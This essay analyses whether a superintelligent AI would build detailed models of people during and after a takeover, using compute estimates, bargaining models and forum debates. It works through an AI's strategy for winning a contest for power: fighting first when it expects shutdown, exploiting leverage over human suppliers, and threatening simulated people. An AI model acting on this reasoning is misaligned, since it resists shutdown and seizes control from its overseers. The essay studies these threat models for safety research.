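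Chen and colleagues compared several planning methods on 40 computer-generated mazes, varying the penalties for computation and for keeping each obstacle in mind. The just-in-time method did best under most assumptions. But when the penalty for computation was high and the penalty for keeping obstacles in mind was low, the best method was to include every obstacle from the start, because deciding what to leave out was not worth the effort. Similarly, an AI might find it easier to store simple facts about a billion people than to decide which profiles to delete.

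This would make the AI more like the Stasi than like a distracted manager, at least at the lower levels of detail. The Stasi needed an enormous workforce to collect and read its files, whereas a language model needs very little computation to read an interview. If states thought ordinary people were worth watching even when it meant managing so many informants, needing less labor would hardly give an AI a reason to watch fewer of them.

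However, a government can keep a detailed file on someone without modeling them in detail. The Stasi could store thousands of pages about a person without working out what that person would think in a new situation, and most of those pages could go unread. A record of someone's phone calls does not reason or feel. An AI could therefore know a great deal about everyone and still reserve its most detailed simulations for a few people.

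## Modeling people during a contest for power

An AI that modeled people in detail during a contest for power would have less computation for other work that might help it win. AISafety.info, an introductory guide to AI risk, lists "extremely good psychological models" of specific people among the things a superintelligence could build during a takeover attempt. Whether a person would be worth modeling depends on how much their choices could change the outcome and how much of the AI's compute the model would use.

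### What a small improvement is worth

In a contest for power, the AI can measure both the benefit of a better model and the value of the compute that model uses by their effect on its chance of winning. Suppose the AI wants its computers only for winning, and each extra computer helps a little less than the one before. Then the last 1% of its computers can add at most one percentage point to its chance of winning, because the earlier ones help more and the total can't exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, taking 0.001% of the compute from other uses to run a model lowers the AI's chance of winning by at most 0.001 percentage points.

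To put made-up numbers on the benefit, suppose there is a 5% chance that a head of state's decision settles the contest. If a detailed model makes the AI one percentage point more likely to respond well to that decision, it raises the chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points, which is fifty times the chance lost by using compute on the model. A farmer might have a one in a billion chance of settling the contest, so the same improvement would add only a millionth of the chance lost.

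The break-even point in this example is a one in a thousand chance of settling the contest. If exactly one person's decision will settle it, everyone's chances add up to 100%, so at most a thousand people can reach that point. If ten people could each settle it, the limit is ten thousand. The list of closely modeled people is therefore short, whoever they are.

The case for modeling people in detail is stronger when errors are irreversible. An AI that misjudges a harvest can do better next year, and learning from mistakes in this way often takes less effort than building a good model. But it may not get another chance if it misjudges whether an army is about to attack.

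The argument has two weak points. First, a small gain in accuracy is useless if it cannot change what the AI does, however high the stakes, as with the 55% model of the negotiator. Second, returns to compute might not diminish. If the AI were one large calculation away from a breakthrough, the last of its computers could be the most valuable.

### The compute budget

Suppose the AI controls ten million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of 10²², and that emulating one brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. Emulating one person would then use 0.001% of the AI's computing capacity, and emulating a thousand would use 1%. Emulating all eight billion people would take 80,000 times that capacity.

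The assumed speed of each chip is conservative, at about half the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Ten million chips is a lot for one AI, but no longer far-fetched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers about 6.1 million between them. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If that continued, OpenAI would pass the equivalent of ten million H100s in the first half of 2027.

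The world as a whole had far more. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, ten times the assumed budget. An AI might also control far fewer than ten million chips. With a hundredth of the budget, a thousand emulations would use all its computing capacity.

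The assumption about the brain is much less certain, since published estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. The table keeps the budget at 10²² and varies the computation needed for each brain.

| Operations per second for one brain | Share of the budget for one person | People who fit in the whole budget | Budgets needed for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.00001% | 10 million | 800 |
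| 10¹⁷ | 0.001% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 million |
| 10²² | 100% | 1 | 8 billion |

Emulating whole populations is infeasible in every row. Emulating leaders is feasible in the first three rows, but not if a faithful copy requires the detailed electrical behaviour of every cell.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. The LessWrong post on brain emulation estimated that emulating one person would take the memory of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, so ten million chips would hold emulations of only 250 to 1,000 people. The budget covers only one copy of each person running at normal speed, but comparing many possible actions would take repeated runs.

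Other uses for those chips are becoming more valuable. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. An AI in a contest for power would have even more pressing uses for its chips.

Modeling whole populations is too expensive only at the finest level of detail. In Park and colleagues' digital twin study, computing cost $0.72 per person. At that rate, predicting eight billion people's answers from interviews would cost about $5.8 billion. That is a little over a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026, so the obstacle would be getting the interviews.

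### Adversaries, negotiators and decision-makers

A superintelligence would need to know different things about the different people it models closely. With an adversary, it mainly needs to know whether and when they will act against it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which human authorities either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. The AI takes over if they trust it and it fights. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, it gets nothing and they lose the benefits it would have brought.

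Suppose cooperating is worth 1 to the AI if the authorities trust it and 0 if they shut it down, and fighting first is worth 0.4. Cooperating is the better choice as long as the chance of a shutdown is below 60%. An AI that puts the chance at 55% has much more reason to study the authorities further than one that puts it at 5%. Better prediction could make both sides safer, since an AI that wrongly expected a shutdown would start an unnecessary fight.

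An adversary's record is also unusually hard to interpret. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational states fight partly because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. An AI that took a general's public threats at face value could be wrong no matter how many it had read.

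The AI needs to know the least a negotiator would accept. In Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, two sides either divide some resources or fight over them, and fighting destroys some of the resources. A side with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the resources by fighting. If the AI and the humans both think the odds are even, the humans should accept anything above 0.4, which lets the AI keep nearly 0.6. If the humans think they have a 70% chance of winning, they will want at least 0.56, leaving the AI no more than 0.44. If they think their chance is 80%, they will want 0.64, and an AI that still thinks the odds are even would rather fight for its expected 0.4 than keep the remaining 0.36.

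Whether a deal is possible can depend on a single belief, the humans' estimate of their own chances of winning. Goldstein expects people to be overconfident, partly because many assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools. The AI may not need a detailed model to detect this overconfidence.

Other obstacles to agreement are more personal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists several reasons intelligent parties fail to agree, including different notions of fairness, false beliefs about each other's capabilities and intentions, and the inability to commit credibly to a deal. An AI would have to predict what a particular negotiator considers insulting and whether that negotiator's government will keep its word. Bargaining is also most likely during a limited period. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the candidate for a deal as an AI capable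 enough to try to seize power but not capable enough to be sure of success.

The head of an electricity company who is deciding which customers to supply first may be neither hostile to the AI nor bargaining with it. The AI needs to predict that decision, but it also needs to know whether someone else could make the decision irrelevant. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a related result in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. If the AI can get something it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the thing. A group has leverage when the AI can't get the thing elsewhere. An AI therefore seems to have a strong reason to model the head of its only electricity supplier, but little reason to model the head of any one of ten possible suppliers.

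One person can have all three roles. A head of state might consider a strike on Monday, negotiate on Tuesday and sign an energy budget on Wednesday. Predicting each of these actions depends on a different part of how that person thinks, so a single detailed model might be more useful than three narrow ones.

### What the AI may be unable to predict

The compute budget assumes that the AI already has a map of the brain it would emulate, but it probably could not map a living opponent's brain. Even a map would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues note that emulations often need to be fitted to experimental data before they work, and that this fitting can take a lot of computation, which their hardware figures exclude.

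A superintelligence could model how a president makes decisions without examining the president's brain. It could propose many explanations, check each against what the president has done, and keep the ones that fit. Powerful people leave long records to check against. But few past decisions resemble a confrontation with a superintelligence, so several explanations might fit the record equally well and still predict different behavior in that confrontation. Any causal model built this way would therefore have wide margins of error.

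The AI might also not be very good at predicting people yet. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that a future civilisation could reward a young AI for sparing humans, where the AI is just smart enough to take over the world but has not had time to build far more capable successors. A commenter on the post objects that an AI may not have very strong predictive abilities during and immediately after a takeover, when sparing humans would require the greatest sacrifice. The comment is about predicting distant civilisations, which is surely harder than predicting a president the AI can observe, but the AI would rely on the same immature abilities for both.

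There is a little indirect evidence that current models struggle in this setting. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four simulations of real geopolitical crises, in which they chose from fixed lists of actions over several rounds. The models' choices resembled those of human players at first but diverged as the crises went on. Their explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. The evidence is indirect because the models were making their own decisions, not predicting anyone else's. Still, a model whose choices become less like a human's as a crisis develops would be a poor stand-in for a leader during that crisis.

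High stakes can make even a rough prediction of a general useful, because a slight advantage can be worth a lot. The prediction only has to be accurate enough to sometimes improve the AI's choice. If it isn't, raising the stakes doesn't help, and the AI would do better to use the compute on becoming more capable or on plans that don't depend on the general.

Chaos sets a limit that greater intelligence cannot remove. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast multiplies by e (about 2.7) in each period of length τ, an initial error ε grows to an unacceptable size Δ after a time

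T = τ ln(Δ/ε).

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful life of the forecast by only 6.9τ, or about a week if τ is a day. Weather simulations show the same pattern. After about ten days, they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. Events outside the brain can matter just as much, since a heart attack, a storm or a leaked memo could change a decision that the AI would otherwise have predicted correctly.

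An AI could often work around chaos by predicting over short periods and updating as events happen. Even when it cannot predict exactly what a chaotic system will do, it may be able to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and the calculation for the negotiator needed only probabilities. Chaos reduces accuracy most in the most detailed models. An emulation started on Monday might no longer match the real president by Friday, but a causal model in which the president attacks only if the defence minister reports an imminent threat could remain accurate all week, because it does not depend on predicting whether that report arrives.

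### When the AI can do without the prediction

Readers of Heninger and Johnson replied that an intelligent agent does not have to predict everything it deals with. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they have found ways to cope with whatever comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control and away from parts of the table where its path is chaotic. An AI might similarly prefer plans that work whatever any particular person decides, just as a poker program can win without information about its particular opponent.

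This reduces the value of modeling people but may not eliminate it. Suppose the AI has a plan that works 99% of the time whatever people do. A perfect prediction of everyone could then add at most one percentage point to its chance of winning, which is still a thousand times the maximum loss from running a single emulation in the earlier example. In practice, much of the remaining 1% might have nothing to do with people, and no single model would recover all of the rest. Even so, a plan has to be very reliable before prediction stops being worthwhile.

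Plans that work whatever people choose are hardest to find early in a contest for power. If humans run the power stations the AI needs, every plan depends on what those humans choose. Once the AI can run its own, it has less need to predict the people who ran the old ones, but by then those people also have less power to affect it.

Humans also might not be the AI's most important opponents. Epoch AI's estimated ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 overlap, so AIs of similar strength might compete at the same time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes agents that can deceive, hide what they are doing, and appear or disappear at short notice, so humans and other agents have little reason to trust them. Binding commitments could help, but agents that race to make incompatible ones could end up in conflict. An AI facing such rivals might use its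 best models to predict them. If a rival were a version of the same system, the AI could run a copy of itself instead of modeling the rival.

The best reply is that the rivals would still depend on people, who would have to approve their electricity, supply their chips and decide whether to keep them running. Competition could make humans more important. In Mohseni's model, AIs that compete for human partners bid up what humans receive, though never beyond what human cooperation adds to the AIs' output.

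However, that reply changes who is on the list. An engineer who can shut down a rival's data centre might be worth more attention than a general. The reply also no longer holds once the rivals stop depending on people. Humans could then become irrelevant even while the contest continues.

### Whether stakes and predictive ability peak together

All of this depends on timing, because the stakes and the ability to predict people may change in opposite directions. Mohseni's model offers a way to measure the stakes. Let κ be what the AI could produce for its own goals with all the available resources and full human cooperation. Without that cooperation it would produce θκ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If bargaining broke down, humans could also impose losses of γκ. The difference between the AI's best case and a breakdown is therefore

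κ − (θκ − γκ) = (1 − θ + γ)κ.

If the AI would be half as productive without humans (θ = 0.5) and humans could impose losses of 20% (γ = 0.2), they can affect 70% of what it might achieve. If it would keep 95% of its productivity without them and they could impose losses of only 1%, they can affect 6%. A more capable AI has a larger κ, but its compute is also worth more, so this percentage is a better guide than κ to how much modeling is worthwhile.

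Mohseni assumes without proof that greater capability makes an AI more independent and shrinks the losses humans can impose relative to its output. Goldstein relies on a similar picture, in which an AI much weaker than humanity would pose little risk and one much stronger would have no more need for strategy than a person stepping on an anthill. It makes sense for humans and an AI to reason strategically about each other only in the wide range between these extremes.

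A toy calculation shows what this implies. Suppose the AI's capability, k, rises from 0 to 1 while the stakes fall steadily from 1 to 0, and the value of modeling people is proportional to the stakes times predictive ability. The table compares an AI whose predictive ability rises in step with k, one whose ability comes late (as k⁴), and one whose ability comes late while human leverage ends halfway.

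| Capability (k) | Ability rises steadily | Ability comes late | Ability comes late, leverage ends halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stakes are highest at the start, and predictive ability is highest at the end. In the first case, modeling people is still worth a good deal in between. In the last case, its peak value is about a fiftieth as large, because the AI learns to predict people only after they have stopped mattering. The curves are invented, but comparing them shows that the stakes argument requires the AI to become good at predicting individuals while some of them can still stop it.

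In a real contest, the stakes might not fall so smoothly. A side that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack before it does, and a side that is gaining strength may anticipate this and attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capability would make this danger especially severe. In a two-stage version of Mohseni's model, humans can halt the AI's development after the first stage, and they do so if the next agreement would leave them worse off than the current one. The more independent and powerful the AI is about to become, the more reason they have to halt it. Humans could therefore face their most important decision of the contest shortly before they lose the ability to make it, when the AI is better at prediction than it has ever been.

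Late in the contest, fewer people might matter. Mohseni calculates an example in which a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. Even if the AI does not care about the group at all, the group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost fully independent. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much sooner to stay equally well off. The last people worth modeling closely might be a handful of suppliers and officials who control things the AI still needs, and the AI would have more compute for each of them than it had for anyone at the start.

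## Modeling people after the contest is won

Once an AI runs its own power stations and chip factories and no army can reach them, even the last official it had to study matters no more to it than a farmer does. According to the stakes argument, it would then stop modeling anyone in detail. But victory also makes compute less scarce, perhaps by more than it lowers the stakes.

### Why averages might be enough

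An AI in control would still make decisions about people, but most of those decisions, such as how much food to send to a city, would concern large groups. In a large group, errors about individuals tend to cancel out. Suppose the AI predicts that every farmer will harvest the regional average, and is typically wrong by 30% about each one. If the errors are independent, its typical error about the total harvest of a million farmers is 30% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.03%. Perfect models of all million farmers could remove only that 0.03%. A drought would cause errors that don't cancel, but modeling the farmers' minds wouldn't help predict one.

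*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and cares nothing for the humans who own the zinc. The humans can't punish it or flee to a rival AI. But if it took everything, they would produce less in future, so a patient AI takes only part of their output, as a rational autocrat would. It can choose its share without modeling particular people, from one curve showing how the whole population's output responds. For example, if output falls to 1 − t when the AI takes a share t, it collects t(1 − t), which is highest when it takes half.

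Thompson's AI spares people because they produce something it wants. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into better trading partners. He compares this to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the automobile was invented.

There might then be nobody left to predict. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and estimates that about 89% of people would die on average. Survivors might have little freedom to act unpredictably. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might put them in shelters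 while it destroyed the biosphere. It could supply a shelter based on people's average needs for food and air.

### How far the price of compute falls

The main challenge to this argument is that detailed models could come to need only a tiny fraction of the available computing power. Bostrom mentions a planetary computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second. Emulating all eight billion people at 10¹⁷ operations per second each would take just under 10⁻¹⁵ of its capacity. That capacity is 10²⁰ times the 10²² operations per second assumed for the contest. If the price of an operation falls in proportion, a detailed model can lose value by the same factor and still be worth running.

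The uncertainty about how much computation it takes to emulate a brain matters much less at this scale. At 10²² operations per second, a single emulation would have used all of the AI's computing power during the contest, but a planetary computer could emulate everyone with less than a ten-billionth of its capacity. Even at 10³⁰, the top of the published range, emulating everyone would take only 0.8% of that capacity.

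The AI might not need a planet either. Bostrom also mentions Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, ten of these computers would match the contest budget, and the number needed to emulate everyone would fit in about a cubic metre.

Capacity would have to double about 16 times from the contest budget before the AI could emulate everyone at once, and about 66 times to reach 10⁴². At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, those doublings would take roughly 12 and 48 years, though an AI with robot factories could probably expand capacity much faster.

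However, once the AI had won, it could give up much less by using compute to model people, even before it built any new chips. During the contest, an extra computer could help decide who controlled the future, but right after victory, using that computer to model someone would only delay the AI's expansion. Greenblatt estimates that a delay of up to a year would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, because the universe is so large and long-lived.

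If a year's delay loses exactly a billionth of everything the AI could achieve, and using 0.001% of its chips slows its expansion by 0.001%, then emulating one person for a year delays the expansion by about five minutes and loses 10⁻¹⁴ of that total. The table compares this loss with those in the other two stages. For the planetary computer, it assumes that the AI's results are proportional to the computing it does.

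| Stage | Share of capacity for one emulation | Improvement needed to justify it, as a share of everything the AI could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| During the contest | 10⁻⁵ | up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Just after victory, with the same chips | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| With a planetary computer | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻²⁵ |

Low stakes therefore rule out detailed models only if they fall below these thresholds, and it isn't obvious that they would. In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Suppose the chance is exactly one in a billion, the AI would lose everything if trouble came, and all eight billion people contribute equally to the risk. Each person then accounts for an expected loss of about 10⁻¹⁹ of what the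 AI could achieve.

On these made-up numbers, emulating an average person just after victory would be a waste, even if it removed that person's whole share of the risk. It would become worthwhile with a planetary computer. The models would become less detailed after the takeover and more detailed again later, which the stakes argument does not predict.

The risk would probably not stay constant, though. People who could sabotage a few data centres might be harmless to a computer the size of a planet. If their share of the risk fell by more than a factor of about a million in the meantime, emulating them still would not be worthwhile. The AI might also be able to remove the risk with fewer resources than emulation would take.

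Compute would stay scarce if the winning AIs were still fighting each other. Greenblatt lists an uncontrolled industrial race between AIs as one reason they might not spare humans, and Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Because every chip would still affect the outcome and humans no longer would, an AI in that position would have less reason to model people in detail than at any other time.

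### Would an AI spend anything on a minor aim?

So far, the AI has modeled people only to protect its main goal. It might also have weaker motives, such as mild curiosity about people or a slight wish for them to do well. A long dispute under Greenblatt's notes concerns whether a weak motive would lead an AI to use any resources to keep people alive. The question applies equally to modeling them.

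Both sides agree that sparing people would take a tiny share of the AI's resources. Greenblatt puts it at less than a billionth for keeping them physically alive, and perhaps a trillionth for keeping them only as uploads (emulations made from brain scans). In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI collecting all the Sun's light would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. In a question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly.

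Arnault's refusal shows that people don't pay for something just because they can afford it. But Christiano notes that most people and societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many minor goals. His examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

Greenblatt originally put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He thought there was roughly a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it would exist and be enough. A reader on Redwood Research's site could not put the chance of AIs caring "even a little" above 10–15%, reasoning that developers who had managed to make an AI care about actual humans would probably have prevented the takeover too.

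A critic in the comments disputes that an AI would devote resources to something just because it cares about it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, with no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Similarly, preserving Earth might mean giving up only one galaxy in a billion, but that galaxy has a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for what it values most.

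The disagreement is easier to see in a simple formula. Suppose an AI divides its resources R between a main aim, which gets x, and a minor one, which gets y. It values a unit of the minor aim only a billionth as much, so b = a/10⁹. If it maximises

ax + by,

every unit it moves to the minor aim loses a and gains only b. It therefore spends nothing on the minor aim, however rich it becomes. If each extra unit of either aim matters less than the one before, the AI might instead maximise

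a ln x + b ln y.

The best choice is then y = Rb/(a + b), or about a billionth of its resources. The critic thinks Greenblatt's argument needs something like the second formula.

Greenblatt says he isn't relying on diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He defines slight caring as a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He distinguishes this from a slight preference, as in the case of the peaches and apples. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

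The critic accepts that humans often care in this way but considers it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Needing a long plan would also make preservation less likely. An AI that slightly liked the idea of preserving Earth might do so if it took a single action, but if it took many steps, the AI would have many chances to switch to something it liked more. Another commenter thinks a superintelligence is particularly unlikely to share the human tendency to ignore scale, because that tendency would weaken its abilities in general.

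Greenblatt's reply is partly true by definition. If caring slightly means being willing to give up a billionth of its resources, an AI that cares slightly will give them up, and the open question is how likely an AI is to care in that way. In a later comment, he estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. The critic is right about an AI that maximises one simple total, but nobody has shown that training produces such an AI. Both sides argue mainly from how humans behave, which is weak evidence about either kind of AI.

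If Greenblatt is right, compute would hardly limit the detail of the AI's models. A billionth of a planetary computer could emulate everyone more than a million times over, and a trillionth could emulate everyone more than a thousand times. The level of detail would depend on what the AI's small motive was. A wish to keep people fed would require almost no detail, while curiosity about how they think could require a lot.

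If the critic is right, the AI would devote no capacity to curiosity, even though emulating everyone would take less than a quadrillionth of what it has. But this applies only to aims that compete with its main goal. Reducing a small risk of losing everything serves that goal, so the critic's AI would do it whenever the benefit outweighed the resources used. It might study a possible saboteur very carefully while having no interest in anyone harmless.

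Modeling people also takes far fewer resources than keeping them alive. Emulating everybody once would take a share of the planetary computer about half a million times smaller than the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. An AI that refused to spare Earth's sunlight might therefore still run models of the people it had killed, if the models were useful to it.

Even an AI with a use for the models might never get around to making them. Greenblatt notes that human organisations rarely act on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, because organising anything takes effort. He thinks this is less of a problem for AIs in the middle of a vast industrial expansion.

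### Particular people or typical ones

An AI might want detailed models of people after victory for several reasons. Some would require it to model the real farmer, while for others a model of anyone similar would be enough.

| Reason for detail | Whom the AI would need to model |
|---|---|
| Remaining resistance | Particular people, probably few |
| Concern for what people want | Particular people, possibly all of them |
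| Preserving people as uploads | Particular people, but it need not run the copies |
| Research on how civilizations arise | Typical people |
| Trade with distant civilizations | Either, depending on what the buyer wants |
| Threats | Usually typical people |

Soares argues that the main remaining threat to the AI would be a second superintelligence, since people who have built one could build another. The people most worth modeling would then be the engineers who know how. But Soares expects that killing everyone would be easier for the AI than monitoring them reliably. A commenter replies that the AI could assign several AI police officers to each person, which would not take a lot of resources compared with keeping the person alive.

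Killing opponents and guarding them both reduce the need for detailed models. A guard who is always present has to recognise an attempt to build a rival AI and stop it, which is much easier than predicting the attempt months ahead. Like the Stasi, the AI could watch particular people without simulating how they think. Resistance would justify very detailed models mainly if the AI could neither kill its opponents nor guard them, in which case the contest would not really be over.

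An AI that cared about people could have more reason to model them in detail than one that wanted only to control them. In his estimates, Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death unless that person would be fine with it on reflection. To meet this standard, the AI would have to predict what a particular person would think after long consideration, which is much harder than predicting which of two offers a negotiator will accept tomorrow. A commenter imagines the AI deciding that it already knows what someone would want if they thought about it for a month or so.

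The AI could often ask people instead of simulating them, and give them a month to deliberate. That might not work if it had to decide whether to scan them before its factories made Earth uninhabitable. An AI that cared about people might also care about its models of them, and avoid simulating a month of someone's anxious deliberation.

An AI with a distorted form of concern for people might not need real ones. The reader on Redwood Research's site expects that if some trace of human-friendly training survived a takeover, the AI would most likely run crude simulations of humans who praised its work around the clock. Another commenter compares this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, is more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence that decided to preserve a future for humanity would have no reason to do so badly,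 within the resources it set aside. Doing it well would presumably include understanding what individuals want.

**Preserving people as uploads.** An upload has to be extremely detailed because its purpose is to preserve someone. A model used only to predict a negotiator's decision can leave out everything that doesn't affect that decision, such as childhood memories, but an upload without those memories would have lost part of the person.

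Estimates differ on how much more an AI would give up by keeping people alive than by emulating them. One commenter estimates that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations per second, enough for 10²² emulations at 10¹⁷ each. Greenblatt thinks the difference is much smaller, because in both cases the main loss is the initial delay while the AI rounds people up to scan or shelter them.

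The AI could also store uploads without running them. A commenter points out that it might keep them paused until it met aliens who valued biological minds. Greenblatt agrees that an upload that never runs again is effectively dead, but expects the AI would run some, because this would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. A paused upload does no computation, so it predicts nothing and presumably feels nothing, but the AI could still run it later to ask that person a question.

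The AI probably could not map a living opponent's brain during the contest, but after winning it could scan and upload anyone it liked. If the scan destroyed the brain, however, even an excellent model of a head of state would be no use for predicting that person, who would already be dead.

**Research on how civilizations arise.** A paperclip-making AI that expected to meet other superintelligences in space might want to know what they would be like. In the forum post *Our Reality*, the AI finds out by simulating civilizations that might create such superintelligences. It runs more simulations of high-tech civilizations that arise early in the universe's history, because their AIs would have had time to occupy more space.

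This research needs a realistic sample of civilizations, and the real farmer is no more useful for that than an invented one. But the invented farmer might be simulated in just as much detail. Bostrom suggests that simulations of human history may have negligible scientific value to a vastly more intelligent civilization, which is a reason to doubt that the research would happen on a large scale. Such a civilization might be able to learn what it wanted to know from much cruder models.

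**Trade with distant civilizations.** An AI might preserve people because somebody else would reward it for doing so. It could sell them to aliens it met later, which Soares also finds plausible. It might also take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of the plausibility of AIs caring about human survival to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences. He gives trade a 75% chance of making it worthwhile to keep people alive, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

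The detail needed depends on the buyer. Altruists might insist that the original people survive and live as they wish. Other buyers, whom one commenter calls curious zookeepers, might accept anyone authentically human. The same commenter argues that uploads would appeal to the widest range of buyers, since the AI could later rebuild a solar system for them if necessary. The reader on Redwood Research's site doubts there would be many buyers, because even kind aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular and not feel that a trillion other happy beings made up for it.

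For acausal trade, the AI would also have to model the other party. It could not observe a distant civilization, so it could only infer what such civilizations are typically like. Christiano describes a similar arrangement in which humans who kept control of their own AIs simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would want to know what the people running the simulation were likely to reward. Its models of the people under its control would help only as examples of how humans think.

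**Threats.** An AI could threaten to harm people to extract something from whoever cared about them, or another party could pay it to carry out such a threat. Greenblatt is unsure why anyone would want to kill such a powerless group of humans or do something equally bad to them, but mentions threats as one possible reason and thinks the results would probably be worse than death.

If the AI threatened to harm simulated people, the target would probably be a distant civilization or another AI, since nobody left on Earth would have much to give up. If the target cared about conscious beings in general, the AI could threaten typical simulated people and would have no reason to copy anyone in particular. It would need a specific person, such as a head of state, or a faithful upload of them, only if the target cared about that person and could detect a substitute. A target that could not check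 what the AI was doing might not be able to tell whether the victims existed at all.

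## How many detailed models this would produce, and whether they could suffer

The stakes argument implies that an AI fighting for power would model only a few people closely, but it could run each of those models many times. Suppose it has an emulation of a head of state and needs to announce that it controls the power grid. It could try a polite announcement on the model, reset it and try a threat, then reset it again and try a bribe. Each attempt is a counterfactual run, meaning one use of a model to predict what a person would do if the AI acted in a certain way.

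Arbital points out that an AI in a world of seven billion people could make more than seven billion models, because it might consider many possibilities for each person. If the AI doesn't know whether the president is bluffing, it could run some versions of the president who are and some who aren't. Monte Carlo methods, which are common in statistics, work this way, running a model many times with different random settings and counting how often each result occurs.

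### A billion runs of a thousand people

Suppose an AI models a thousand people, tests 10,000 plans on each, and runs every plan 100 times because people's reactions depend partly on mood and chance. These made-up numbers give a billion runs. If each run covers an hour of the person's life, the runs add up to about 114,000 years. Whether anyone experiences those years depends on whether the models are conscious.

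A hundred runs per plan is a reasonable number. If a president would accept an offer half the time, an estimate of that chance from 100 runs would typically be off by 5 percentage points, while an estimate from ten runs would typically be off by 16 points.

If each brain took 10¹⁷ operations per second to emulate, the billion runs would use the full contest budget of 10²² operations per second for about 14 months. If memory limited the AI to 1,000 emulations at a time, each running at five times human speed, they would take 23 years.

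An AI in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to do most of this work with models that need less computation. It could screen the 10,000 plans with a digital twin or a causal model, and emulate the person's reaction only to the ten most promising. If all 100 runs of a plan start with the same half hour, it could also compute that half hour once, save the result and branch from there, which nearly halves both the computation and the simulated time.

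| What the AI emulates | Simulated time | Time on the contest budget |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand people, 10,000 plans each | 114,000 years | 14 months |
| A thousand people, ten plans each | 114 years | 10 hours |
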